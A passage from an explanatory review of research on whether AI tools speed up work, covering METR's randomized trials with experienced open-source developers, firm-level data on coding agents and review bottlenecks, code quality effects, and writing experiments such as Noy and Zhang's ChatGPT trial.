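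The advantage was mainly among senior lawyers, who were ahead by 0.45 standard deviations. Among juniors, AI led to more good work and more poor work. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can learn much from an AI's drafts, because a senior lawyer can see why a suggested claim is better than their own, while a junior may only copy it. Juniors' work had also improved the most while they had the tool, so a firm that looked only at that work would have concluded that they benefited most.

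## METR's trials with experienced programmers

The programmers and consultants in the learning trials were working on something new to them, but much professional programming is done by people who have worked on the same code for years and know it well. METR ran a randomised trial of AI on that kind of work in early 2025. Its attempt to repeat the trial failed because too many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

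According to Simon Willison's weblog, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit whose founder, Beth Barnes, used to work on alignment at OpenAI. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It studies how much AI speeds up programmers because it wants to know when AI will start to accelerate its own development.

### Sixteen programmers on their own projects

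Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

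Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. For the other tasks, they could use a search engine but not generative AI. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each, and recorded their own time, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

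Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not be mistaken for an effect of AI. The list of tasks was also fixed before each task was randomly assigned to a condition, so the work was the same whether or not AI was allowed. Studies that count pull requests or lines of code, by contrast, can show a rise when people merely split their work into smaller pieces or write longer code.

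With AI allowed, tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. To get this figure, the researchers fitted the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × *AI* + *δ* × log *F*

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios, so *e* to the power *β* is the time with AI divided by the time without it, for tasks with the same forecast. Here *β* was about 0.17, which gives 1.19.

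The equation includes the forecast because assigning tasks by coin toss doesn't balance the two groups perfectly. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be a little harder. Their average forecast time without AI was 116 minutes, compared with 106 for the others. Comparing average times alone would have shown a 34% slowdown, and adjusting for the harder tasks accounts for most of the difference between that and 19%.

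The extra time did not obviously produce better work. The researchers found the pull requests similar in quality. Developers spent 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it wasn't, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Before the tasks were randomised, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial and dozens of hours of work, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were no more accurate. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning specialists 38%.

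These figures mean that on a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, developers took 119 minutes with it and thought they had taken 80. The work took about 1.5 times as long as they believed. An error that large would cancel out any self-reported speedup below about 1.5 times, which is a reason to be careful with surveys, including METR's own 2026 survey of technical workers.

The developers estimated reasonably well in general, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They could also tell which tasks suited AI. It didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast that it would save at least a third of the time, and the smaller the saving they forecast, the larger the slowdown. But they overrated AI by a similar amount on all kinds of tasks.

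This mistake helps explain how an optional tool could make people slower. A developer who knew that AI would waste time on a task could have left it off. Screen recordings show that the developers used AI on about five in six of the tasks where it was allowed.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of these recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and people may judge how long a job took partly by how tiring it was.

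After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although AI had slowed the group down on average. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that the developers did so only because they misjudged their speed. Some may have been willing to take longer if the work was easier.

### Explanations and criticisms

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI and the developers' familiarity with their code. AI slowed developers down more on tasks they rated themselves expert at. It could help a great deal on unfamiliar tasks, and one developer who was new to a feature of the version-control system Git estimated that AI had saved three hours.

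The projects were also large and old, and developers reported that AI performed poorly on them, sometimes editing unrelated parts of a file. Much of what contributors needed to know was not written down, such as why one odd-looking line had to stay because of older data. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. All of them reported having to modify the code they accepted. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and solving it by hand.

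These causes resemble those in the SUV experiment, where ordinary search was already right more than 90% of the time. An expert working on familiar code is also a very strong baseline. Becker and colleagues warned that their result doesn't carry over to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

Inexperience with Cursor may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but AI slowed them down about as much as the rest, and the slowdown did not shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer known to have more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, which suggested that the benefits came later. After publication, however, a second developer told the researchers that they had also had more than 100 hours of experience, and AI had slowed that developer down. Including both changes the estimate for very experienced users from roughly 25%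 faster to about no difference, though two people are too few to show whether long experience helps.

Several other objections mattered little. Times from the screen recordings gave a 25% slowdown, compared with 24% from the developers' own records of the same tasks. The researchers found forbidden use of AI in only 3 of 54 recordings, far less than in the first pilot of the library-learning trial. Four developers left some AI-allowed tasks unfinished and three left some AI-forbidden ones, but the developers who finished everything still showed a 21% slowdown.

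Developers may have done more with AI than they would have without it, which is harder to rule out. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, though this could be chance and longer code is not necessarily better. A trial that measures time on fixed tasks would miss any extra value. But the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, so expanding tasks doesn't seem to have caused the slowdown.

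The trial's main weakness is that it had only 16 developers. AI slowed down about three quarters of them and sped up the rest, so another 16 might have produced a different average. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumes that results vary between repeated trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. It estimates that a repeat could plausibly find anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, and that the probability that the true average effect was a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The width of the first range comes mostly from that assumption, but the basic point is sound, because METR's interval describes the uncertainty for developers and tasks like the ones it studied, which is less than the uncertainty about programmers in general.

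The trial is good evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 did not speed up experts on code they knew well, and that those experts could not tell. It provides little evidence about how fast programmers work with the much stronger agents of late 2026.

### The follow-up

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, and they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. As before, developers submitted tasks and METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

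In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues published their estimates but said that the data had become an unreliable signal and that they would redesign the experiment.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
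| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR reported "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread because the minus sign means that tasks took less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the returning developers' estimate as essentially unchanged, though it had moved from a 19% increase in time to an 18% decrease. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR considered the follow-up data too compromised to support the claim, made in some posts, that it proved an 18% productivity boost.

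Both new intervals include zero, so even without distortions the follow-up would not have shown that AI made developers faster. The new developers gained less than the returning developers, although the new developers' projects were generally smaller and younger, and the first trial suggested that AI would help more on such projects. This difference may be chance, since the two intervals overlap so much.

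### What distorted the result

The biggest problem was that developers refused to take part. Agents that write and test code by themselves, such as Claude Code and Codex, had spread quickly during 2025, and more and more developers said they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lacked the people who expected the most from AI. They probably also gain the most from it, which would make the estimate too low, but developers in the first trial expected a gain and didn't get one.

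In a METR survey, between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

This bias also hides gains, and the evidence for its direction is stronger here, because developers can tell which tasks suit AI. They could in the first trial, and the blogger TFD found signs that they could in the second (*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, 2026). TFD estimated that AI saved 6% of the time across the whole sample and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers presumably expected an even larger saving on the tasks they held back.

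An invented example shows how much of the time saved this can hide. A developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, or 40 hours in total. With AI, seven of them would take 3.8 hours each and the other three would take one hour each. The total would be 7 × 3.8 + 3 × 1 = 29.6 hours, a saving of 26%. But the developer doesn't want to do the last three by hand, so leaves them off the list of tasks for the trial. METR then randomises only the other seven, and with enough data it would find a saving of 5%.

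The coin toss in this example is fair, and the result is right for the tasks the developer submitted. Recruiting more developers who behaved the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 5%. If four developers in ten held back their three best tasks and the other six submitted everything, the measured saving would be 19%, much closer to the truth. METR similarly said that the bias was limited because the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. The estimate could still be far too low for the heaviest users of AI, who were the most likely not to take part.

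The results leave out the speed gain on the withheld tasks, but the gain in value may be smaller, because some of those tasks may be ones nobody would have done by hand.

Lower pay probably made both kinds of selection worse, since $50 an hour compensated programmers less than $150 did for giving up a favourite tool. This too would make AI look less useful than it was. METR thinks rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection, but the follow-up changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so METR can't separate their effects.

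Some developers also submitted tasks and then didn't finish them when a coin toss assigned them to be done without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks in that group. If people tend to abandon tasks that are going badly, the control group is left with mostly those that went well, which makes working without AI look faster than it is. The forecasts in METR's equation can correct for tasks that were expected to be long, but not for tasks that took longer than expected.

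The last problem is that developers can do something else or start more agents while an agent works, which makes the time spent on a task hard to measure and could bias the results in either direction. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, works on an unrelated task for an hour while the agent writes the code, and then spends 20 minutes checking it. The task took 30 minutes of the developer's time, but measuring from start to finish gives 90, which makes AI look slower. A developer who records only the 30 minutes may leave out the time lost switching between tasks, which makes AI look faster.

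METR mentions two more complications that could shift the result in either direction. Developers said the quality of the finished work, or the amount of documentation and testing it included, differed depending on whether they used AI. Some also attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents.

METR judged that the selection effects made its estimate a likely lower bound on the benefit, and that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. This is very plausible given how much the models had improved. But the judgment rests largely on what developers told METR and on their refusal to work without AI, and the first trial had found that developers could like a tool, keep using it and believe it made them faster when it didn't.

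### Developers who have forgotten how

AI would also look better than it is if programmers had become slower at working without it. According to *cyborg evals*, a post on LessWrong, software engineers now depend so heavily on language models that they would be significantly slower without them than engineers were before the models existed. The post gives the hypothetical case of a task that took people eight hours without AI in 2024 and takes them 20 hours without it today. Becker and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2025, noting that a long-time user might seem to gain from AI only because their unaided skills had declined.

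If an agent lets someone finish that task in five hours, a trial today would find AI four times as fast as working by hand, while a comparison with 2024 would give 1.6 times. A company deciding whether to cancel its subscriptions should use the 20 hours as its baseline, because it needs to know how its present staff would manage without AI. The eight hours are the right baseline for judging whether AI improved on the old way of working, but nobody can measure that any more with people who have lost practice.

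*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, suggests getting around this by replacing the control group with estimates. People with the latest AI would do a set of tasks for which somebody had already estimated the time without AI. Its example is a simple program for running JavaScript code, which might take an unaided person 80 hours. With 50 tasks of about an hour each, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. But an 80-hour project is hard to estimate, and any error in the estimate would carry over into the result.

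METR's alternatives included shorter, more intensive trials with better pay. It also considered randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person would use AI for everything or for nothing. People would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. Another option was to study records of people at work. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code, to find an upper limit on the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later examined how much AI speeds up the work of a whole company.

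### An older model as the baseline

In November 2026 METR tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 from early 2026 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.)

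The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which is the reported speedup of 1.8 times.

This design avoids most of the problems in the follow-up. Participants can't hold back tasks, because METR chooses the task. They have less reason to refuse, since the worst model they can be assigned was recently among the best. An unfinished job still counts, because the researchers compare how fast the script runs after a given amount of work. Counting only active human time also avoids the problem of how to treat the hours when an agent works alone, though the result may differ from the calendar time saved.

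A fixed task is less realistic than the earlier trials, in which developers worked on their own projects. The 2025 results suggest that AI helps most on unfamiliar work, so a task that METR supplies may show a larger gain than people would get on code they know. Making a script faster also suits AI well because an agent can time each attempt and check immediately whether it helped.

The 1.8-fold speedup could also correspond to a large or a small difference in the finished script. Suppose, as an invented example, that Opus 4.6 users cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours, and Fable 5 users reach 20 minutes in 4.4 hours. If further improvements are harder to find, the Fable 5 users may only reach 18 minutes by the end. They would have reached 20 minutes 1.8 times as fast, but their final script would take only 10% less time to run. Time saved and value produced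 can therefore differ even when everyone does the same task.

The larger loss is that the result no longer measures uplift over the way people worked before AI. Estimating that would require multiplying 1.8 by the speedup that Opus 4.6 gives over working by hand, which the pilot didn't measure. If Opus 4.6 gave the same benefit as the tools that the returning developers used in the follow-up, who took 18% less time (a speedup of 1.22 times), the total for Fable 5 would be about 2.2. But the interval for those developers ran from 38% less time to 9% more, so the total could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.9, before allowing for any uncertainty in the 1.8. The multiplication also assumes that gains on one kind of task carry over to another. Each new generation of models would add another speedup to multiply, and with it another source of error.

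The comparison also does not detect harms that both models cause equally. If people understand their code less well when any AI writes it, the pilot would not show that loss. The same goes for mistakes that users of either model fail to notice.

Opus 4.6 is the right baseline for a company that already uses it and is deciding whether to pay for Fable 5, but the company also needs to know whether a gain on a single task appears in ordinary work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studied developers in mid-2026, when they had Fable 5 for three days, lost access to it, and later got it back. While they had it, the share of their pull requests that projects accepted was only 1.4 percentage points higher than during the suspension, with a confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Developers named Fable 5 in 82.3% of their pull requests in the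 first three days but in only 26.9% in the two weeks after access returned.

This doesn't contradict METR's pilot, because an acceptance rate doesn't measure the hours spent on each pull request. Someone who finishes the same work in half the time has the same acceptance rate. But it does mean that a 1.8-fold speedup on a script can't be used to estimate the effect on finished software.

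## From more code to more finished software

METR's pilot timed people on one script, but a company that pays for coding tools wants to know whether it ships more software. Developers save the code they write in bundles called commits, and one or more commits go into a pull request. A colleague has to accept the pull request before the company puts the new code into the product its customers use. A tool that speeds up writing code may not speed up shipping by the same amount. Companies that cite how much code their AI writes, as Anthropic does, are measuring only the first step.

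The early trials of coding assistants also timed people on a single task and did not follow the work through to finished software. In 2023 Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which then worked as an autocompletion tool, took 56% less time. Google ran a trial with its own engineers on a more realistic task and measured a time saving of about 21%.

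Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work in field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third, unnamed company. They gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot, and the number of pull requests each developer completed per week rose by about 26%. Completed pull requests are a much better measure than the time someone takes to write a web server, and random assignment makes this result more trustworthy than most of the evidence that follows. But a pull request is still a piece of code, and a customer may never benefit from it.

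### Coding agents at 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows code further toward finished software. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software that shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover about 300 million work events by 700,000 workers at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. They include code on GitHub, tasks in Jira (a program for assigning and tracking work), meetings, and use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript only to check that it disclosed nothing confidential.

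Because the firms adopted AI at different times, the researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare adopters with firms that adopted later or never. They estimated separate effects for assistants, which suggest code as people type or answer questions in a chat window, and for agents, which carry out long tasks with less supervision.

| | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
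|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (could be chance) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (could be chance) | +23% |
| Resolved issues in Jira | Small rise (could be chance) | Small rise (could be chance) |

An issue is a single entry in Jira, such as a bug to fix, and counts as resolved once the work is in the live product. The researchers also counted "epics", or whole projects or features, and found the same small and uncertain rise.

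For agents, the data rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12%. An increase of 10% is still possible, and would be worth a great deal to a software company. But finished work rose at most about half as much as pull requests, which increased by 23%.

A count of issues would miss part of the gain if firms with AI took on bigger issues. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and the average predicted time did not change. That check probably wouldn't detect whether engineers did the same job more thoroughly, for example by writing better tests.

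Firms might also have used the gain to employ fewer people instead of producing more software. For agents, the researchers rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they can rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If a firm resolved the same number of issues with 10% fewer engineers, each engineer would resolve 11% more, so the researchers can't rule out a moderate gain of this kind.

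The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who never use the tool. In a related post, Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter from the day it starts using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. If half the engineers at a firm used agents and the firm's code grew by 30%, the users' own code would have grown by about 60%. Averaging lowers the estimates for finished work as well as for code, so it can't account for the gap between them.

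### Whether the firms were on similar paths

Chen and Stratton believe that early and late adopters would have followed the same path without AI. They argue that buying software is slow because a firm has to gather information, get security and legal approval and run a pilot, and that the time this takes varies between firms for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast they are growing.

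This is reasonable, but it could fail. A bank takes longer to approve new software than a start-up does, and start-ups tend to grow faster. A firm may also buy agents because it has just raised money or plans to cut staff.

If early adopters would have grown by five percentage points more than the others anyway, in everything they did, the true effect of agents on pull requests would be about 18%, and the upper limit for resolved issues would drop to about 7%. Both original estimates would have been too high, but the gap between code and finished work would remain. A false gap would require something that raised coding activity at the adopting firms while holding back finished work, at about the time they bought agents. A long rebuild of a firm's systems could do this, but many firms would have to have begun one at that point.

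Engineers at firms with no licence may also have used AI through their own accounts. This would make agents look less useful than they are, again for both code and finished work. So the evidence that gains in code only partly carry over to finished software is stronger than the evidence for any one of the percentages.

### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code for revision.

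Review can use up the gain. Suppose a team has 300 working hours a week, and each pull request takes two hours to write and one to review, so the team finishes 100 a week. Agents then cut the writing to one hour. If a review still takes an hour and everyone shares the reviewing, the team can finish 150. If a review takes an hour and a half, because the code is longer and needs more corrections, the team can finish 120. If reviews take that long and only the senior engineers may do them, with 100 hours a week between them, the team finishes about 67, fewer than before it had agents, and unreviewed code piles up.

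More comments and revisions don't necessarily mean that worse software reaches customers, since reviewers may be catching the problems. In an earlier post summarising a preliminary version of its partners' research, which covered 500 firms, Jellyfish said that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. A firm that relied on that post would not have expected to need more reviewers for agents' code.

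*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of AI-written pull requests disagree on whether the requests are larger or smaller than human ones and on how much effort they take to review, even though many use the same dataset. The results depend on which agents and projects the researchers include. Chen and Stratton avoid some of this difficulty because they compare everything a firm's engineers submit before and after adoption instead of identifying which requests an AI wrote.

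A firm can clear its review queue by reviewing code less carefully. *3100 Opinions* cites research on reviewers who trust AI suggestions too much, judge code by how plausible it looks, or approve it after barely looking at it. If these habits became common, measured pass-through would rise because of overreliance.

### Code written and software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among individual developers. The study combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot to compare three generations of tools: autocompletion in 2022; agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code; and agents that work alone and return with a pull request, such as OpenAI's Codex.

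Nobody assigned these developers to use AI, so the results depend heavily on the comparison group. Because people tend to pick up a new tool when they are busy, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request at the same time the previous year. Using the previous year also made it less likely that the comparison group was using AI without leaving a public trace.

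The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to each developer's earlier output. The last column counts only work the agents themselves submitted.

| | Autocompletion | Agents working alongside | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
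| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not applicable |

A release is a numbered version of a program that its developers publish for others to use. Agents working alone could not publish one, so there is no release figure for them. Adding up the gains from each generation of tools gives the paper's headline figures of 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. But the autocompletion figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody observed a single group of developers making the whole gain.

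These percentages are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, partly because Demirer and colleagues average the percentage gains of individual developers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their gains are 100% and 10%. The average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%, from 101 to 112. Agents that work alongside developers raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers, who had averaged less than one commit every two weeks, and by 62% among the most active.

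Some of the gain may also come from developers adopting tools when they are already busy. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were more active at first, but the effect did not last. Developers who took up Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still making 23% more commits months later. Docker may make people more productive, but even if the whole 23% reflects timing, it is far below the 109% for agents.

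The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits. Most developers rarely publish a release, so the estimate covers only those who had published one in the weeks before adoption. Claude Code's adopters published 29% more releases, while the estimated gains for Codex and Copilot's agent were close to zero.

Demirer and colleagues explain the fall-off with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human work, such as checking and testing. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *G*, while the human work at the next stage stays the same. Using the values that best fit the autocompletion results, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

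*G*′ = (0.75 ÷ *G*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 measures how strongly each stage depends on the one before it. The cube corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of turning it into something usable.

Autocompletion raised lines of code by 228%, so *G* starts at 3.28. The formula then gives 1.54 for files, or 54% more. Applying it again at each stage gives 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases, fairly close to the first column of the table. If writing code became instant, *G* would be infinite, but the formula would still give only 9% more releases. According to the model, autocompletion had already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster code-writing could produce on its own.

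The model uses two adjustable values to fit only five results, and the researchers call it highly stylised. It also assumes that human work at the later stages stays fixed, but a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. The model is best read as describing a team that gets a faster way to write code and changes nothing else.

### New apps and the people who use them

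Demirer and colleagues then looked at how much new software was released to the public. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps partly reversed. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. Releases did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

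People did not use more new software as a result. In all three growing stores, the total downloads or ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

This part of the study has no control group, so it can't show that AI caused the increase in apps, although the timing fits. It also can't show why usage stayed flat. The extra apps may be poor, or they may be good but competing for limited attention. Ratings and downloads are rough measures of value, since an app that saves its only ten users an hour a day would count as a failure. The app stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own staff, which is a large part of programmers' work.

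### The quality of the extra code

Extra code can also make a project harder to change later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The study dated each adoption by the project's first Cursor instruction file and compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file. Many of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time.

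He and colleagues also compared the two groups' trends from six months to two months before adoption and found no significant difference. That supports the comparison, but it can't rule out that something else changed in the month a project adopted Cursor.

Adopters made 55% more commits than expected in the first month and 14.5% more in the second, and at first they added several times as many lines of code. After two months, neither measure was detectably higher. The decline in quality lasted longer. A program that scans code for likely faults issued 30% more warnings, and its score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%.

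The rise in warnings came mostly from the projects getting bigger, so a team that had written the same amount of code by hand might have had about as many. But complexity was about 9% higher even than in projects of similar size and growth, which suggests that the code itself was more convoluted.

He and colleagues found some evidence that the messy code slowed projects down, but it doesn't seem to have been enough to end the burst of speed by itself. They estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple, or warnings rise about fivefold, to cancel the gain from Cursor, and neither came close. They think many developers probably tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. That could be because Cursor kept helping people who used it seriously, or because only the people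 it helped kept using it.

A complexity score only predicts that people will find the code hard to work with. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a controlled trial that tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to extend. Nearly all of its 151 participants were professional developers. Some first added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned new developers to extend one of the resulting versions without using AI. The new developers took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the previous developer had used AI. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower for developers with AI than for those without it.

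So AI-assisted code was not noticeably harder to take over, at least after one feature in one application. The trial could have missed a small difference, which would add up over hundreds of changes. The Cursor study covers months of accumulated changes, but its measures come from a scanner, and no trial has yet compared how people work on code after a year of heavy AI use and after a year without it. The one-feature trial gives a company deciding now some reassurance about individual changes, but little evidence about the state of a whole codebase.

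### Time to reorganise

Defenders of AI tools can reply that these studies came too early. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) describes how firms that adopt a major new technology must redesign their processes and train their staff, which takes time and money before any gain appears in the figures. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because performance dips before it rises.

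McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a curve in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run but did better later. The early losses were concentrated among older businesses. Software firms don't have to install robots, so their dip may be smaller and shorter. But coding agents spread only during 2025, and Chen and Stratton's data for the August version end in March 2026, so most of their firms had used agents for no more than about a year.

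The reply is plausible. Reorganising the invented team so that everyone reviews raises its output from 67 finished pull requests a week to 120, with no improvement in the AI. But the argument can be used to excuse any disappointing result. To make it testable, its supporters would have to say by when the gains should appear and on which measure.

One study does suggest that preparation helps. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects by how developed their written instructions for AI agents were when they adopted the agents. Lines of code added rose by 68.7% in projects with more mature instructions and by 48.1% in less prepared ones. Quality also declined less in the better-prepared projects, and this gap widened over time. However, teams that write careful instructions are probably careful in other ways and may also have used better models, so another team might not get the same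 benefit from writing a few pages of instructions.

Better tools could also raise pass-through by taking over later stages of the work. This had begun to happen in Demirer and colleagues' data. Agents working alone raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, so part of their help came at a stage closer to release. The researchers expect the bottleneck to keep moving towards the end of the process. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, published in September 2026, reports their view that AI will be able to ease the human bottlenecks as it improves.

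In late 2026 there was still little evidence that the extra code had led to more finished software. The study of developers who lost and regained access to Fable 5 found little change in the share of their pull requests that projects accepted. Chen and Stratton updated their paper on 14 November 2026 with data to August, covering 445 million work events at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), a software developer, argues in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the update supports the view that engineers are producing code faster than they can read it.

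## Writing with a chatbot, timed and graded

Researchers who compare writing with and without AI usually time the writers and ask other people to grade the texts, because they can't test an email or a report by running it, as programmers can with code.

Later trials mostly follow the pattern set by *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023). In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals through Prolific, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Each task was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone did the first task without ChatGPT. Then a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second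 task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups went through a similar sign-up process.

Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 depending on their grades. Three experienced professionals from the writer's own occupation graded each text from 1 to 7, without knowing which group the writer was in.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less. Grades were 18% higher with ChatGPT, or 0.45 standard deviations. The effect of using ChatGPT was probably larger than these differences, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and 10% to 20% of the control group did.

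ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers. In the control group, people who wrote well on the first task tended to do so on the second, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. In the ChatGPT group, the correlation was 0.14. Writers with low first grades gained one to two points, while those with high first grades kept their grades, and both saved about ten minutes.

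The main reason seems to be that most people handed in ChatGPT's writing. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but on average they spent only 3.3 minutes on the text after pasting it in. People who edited for longer didn't get higher grades, and the submitted texts scored no better than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers also had graded. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, calls this "passive pasting" and suggests it may explain much of the levelling in simple writing tasks. Campagner and colleagues would call the result augmentation without synergy. It helps an employer who needs a decent press release, but it doesn't mean the weaker writers had become better at writing.

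*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found this levelling again in a trial of 1,174 adults, where access to AI cut the gap in task scores between more and less educated people from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations.

### What short writing tasks leave out

Noy and Zhang's tasks needed clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose, the kind ChatGPT writes best. A participant could describe the whole task in a short prompt, and didn't need to know anything about a particular company or get precise facts right. At work, someone writing to a customer about a late delivery has to know what the company promised and when the goods will arrive.

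Participants' reports from their jobs suggest that this matters. They rated ChatGPT's usefulness at 4.4 out of 5 in the experiment, but two weeks later those using it at work rated it 3.66. About a third of non-users said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. Current chatbots can search the web and read a company's files, which makes this less of an obstacle.

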